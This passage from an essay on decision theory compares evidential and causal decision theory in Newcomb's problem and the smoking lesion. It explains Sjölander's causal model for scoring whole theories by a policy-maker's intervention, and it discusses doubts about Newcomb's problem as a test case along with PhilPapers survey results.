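| Non-smokers, if the lesion were equally common in both groups | 50% | $500,000 |

If we simply count people's outcomes, refraining does much better than smoking. Smoking does better only if we make the lesion about as common among non-smokers as among smokers, and in this population it isn't. The last two rows show the groups we would get by assigning people at random to smoke or refrain, which is an intervention. The list of worlds therefore already includes the causal assumption before we count outcomes.

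The same choice arises in Newcomb's problem, and both ways of counting are accurate. One-boxers are richer if we compare people who chose for themselves, even when the predictor goes by church membership, but two-boxers are richer if we compare the groups in the randomised trial of acts.

If we count people as we find them, a woman who first hears about the boxes this morning can learn from the figures that it is good to be a one-boxer. She needs a further principle to turn that into a recommendation. Schwarz describes one, which is to choose an act by asking whether agents who do well in this situation are disposed to perform it. He traces a whole family of theories to this idea, including FDT, Meacham's cohesive theory and Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Each is a theory of choice that people can accept or reject, and none is part of the data on winnings.

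Someone who believes strictly in counting might refuse to give the woman any advice. If her choice can't change which world is actual, perhaps there is nothing to recommend, and we can only find out which kind of agent she is. This position is consistent, but it no longer supports one-boxing. It also doesn't help her, because she still has to decide what to do. As soon as she compares how things go if she takes one box with how they go if she takes both, she is reasoning counterfactually in the broad sense.

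### A score for whole theories

Sjölander complains that writers often announce which theory does best in Newcomb's problem without saying what "best" means. He also thinks we can't use the theories' own formulas as the score, because they rate acts rather than theories, and because EDT and CDT would each win by its own formula. He wants one measure that applies to every theory, and he builds a causal model in which to define it.

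The model, part of which came up with the six-line program, has six variables:

```
G = facts the predictor may use, such as age and schooling
D = the agent's decision theory, which may depend on G
M = her subjective model of the world, which may depend on G and D
Y = 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing, otherwise 0; depends on G and D
A = 1 if she takes both boxes, otherwise 0; depends on D, M and G
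U = x × A + z × (1 − Y)
```

Here x is the small prize and z is the large one. Each of the first five lines also has its own random input, and an "agent" is one complete set of values for these inputs. The variable M separates what an agent believes from what is true, a distinction that Sjölander finds missing from most of the literature. Evidential and causal agents apply their usual formulas to their own subjective models.

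The score of a theory d is the average payoff that would result if Sjölander's policy-maker, whom we met earlier, imposed it on the whole population:

E(U(d)) = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1)).

A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the forecast that would occur if everyone followed d. Working out the score for Newcomb's problem takes several assumptions.

- An agent's subjective model is correct, at least in the part that her own theory uses.
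- Her act has no effect on the forecast, which comes first, and the forecast has no effect on her act, because she doesn't know what it is.
- The predictor is accurate enough that EDT recommends one box.
- If two theories recommend the same act to everybody, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either.

The last assumption rules out the possibility that followers of CDT are harder to predict than other people who take both boxes. It also means that comparing EDT with CDT covers many other theories, since any theory that tells everyone to take one box scores the same as EDT, and any theory that tells everyone to take both scores the same as CDT.

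Under these assumptions, everyone takes both boxes if the policy-maker imposes CDT, and nobody does if she imposes EDT. Subtracting EDT's score from CDT's leaves x − z × Δ, where Δ is again the rise in the probability of a two-boxing forecast. So CDT does better only when Δ is below x/z, the threshold of 0.001 from earlier, which means the forecast must depend very little on how people decide. Suppose that imposing CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast from 40% to 40.05%. The average agent gains $1,000 and loses $500, so CDT does better. If the chance rises to 41% instead, the loss is $10,000 and EDT does better.

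Lewis's argument also uses the figure of 0.001, but for a different purpose. EDT recommends taking one box if a two-boxing forecast is more common among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than 0.001. EDT outscores CDT if imposing one theory rather than the other *changes* the chance of that forecast by more than 0.001. With a predictor that bases its forecasts on schooling, the first condition can hold without the second. In that case, agents who follow EDT take one box, but the policy-maker would have done better to teach them CDT.

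Sjölander proves a more general result for problems in which a theory affects people's payoffs only through the acts it recommends. If agents' beliefs are correct, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and his own personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory. For example, suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off refraining. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke because smoking is better on average, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what is better for her. The result covers the smoking lesion. It doesn't cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to people's theories, because a theory then affects payoffs through the prediction as well as the act.

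This explains why the taunt about riches has more force in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking lesion case. People who refrain from smoking are better off on average, but teaching everyone to refrain would save no lives. Teaching everyone to take one box would make most of them rich if the predictor bases its prediction on how they decide.

### Whose question does the score answer?

Sjölander's measure is an intervention on the decision theory. It has the same form as CDT's formula, with a theory in place of an act, so a causal decision theorist can accept the result without changing her mind about which boxes to take. MacDermott and colleagues address much the same question for a single agent by intervening on its decision rule.

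An evidential theorist might object that the score favours causal reasoning from the start. She could propose E(U | D = d) instead, the average payoff of people who actually follow theory d. When the predictor bases its predictions on schooling, this measure can favour EDT even though imposing EDT would make people poorer. Sjölander's measure seems better for a policy-maker, who wants to know what her policy would achieve. But choosing between the measures raises the same dispute over whether to condition or intervene, now about theories rather than acts.

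Timing matters too, as it did in the randomised trial of rules, because Δ is zero after the forecast. Sjölander says the right measure depends on whose viewpoint we adopt, and he adopts the policy-maker's. His model gives the policy-maker a precise answer, which much of the earlier debate did not. But the woman who hears about the boxes this morning is not a policy-maker, and nobody imposed a theory on her before the forecast.

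### Is Newcomb's problem a good test?

When Leong announced his prize, he wrote that most people on LessWrong had rejected CDT because it fails to handle Newcomb's problem. Koen Holtman, who has written explanations of Pearl's causal models, countered in the discussion that most people there have rejected Newcomb's problem as a useful test of decision theories, as he does himself. He thinks the problem seems more influential than it is because people who believe in the test keep writing about it, while those who don't rarely bother.

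Holtman offered no count of either group, so we can't tell who is right about LessWrong, but the objection to the test doesn't depend on that. A good test case has an answer people can agree on before they apply the theories. The smoking lesion comes close, because most people think smoking is fine when it does no harm. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about both the answer and how to score it. Anyone who marks CDT wrong for taking both boxes has therefore already decided to score rules, or to score acts the way EDT does.

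The question may still have an answer. A person in front of the boxes will take one or both, and she may reasonably want to know which choice is better. The problem also helps reveal what a theory holds fixed, which is how MacDermott and colleagues use it.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey that gave two-boxing its narrow lead, 30.81% of the 1,071 respondents who gave an answer chose something other than one box or two, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that of 48 decision theorists, 73% (about 35) favoured two boxes and 21% (about 10) favoured one.

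The specialists know the arguments best, so their majority is some evidence for two-boxing. But it may also reflect who goes into the field and what their teachers believed, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The question also didn't specify how the predictor works, and respondents who imagine a statistical predictor may have good reasons to answer differently from those who imagine a simulation. Finally, the survey counts someone who would take both boxes today as a two-boxer, even if she would teach her children to take one.
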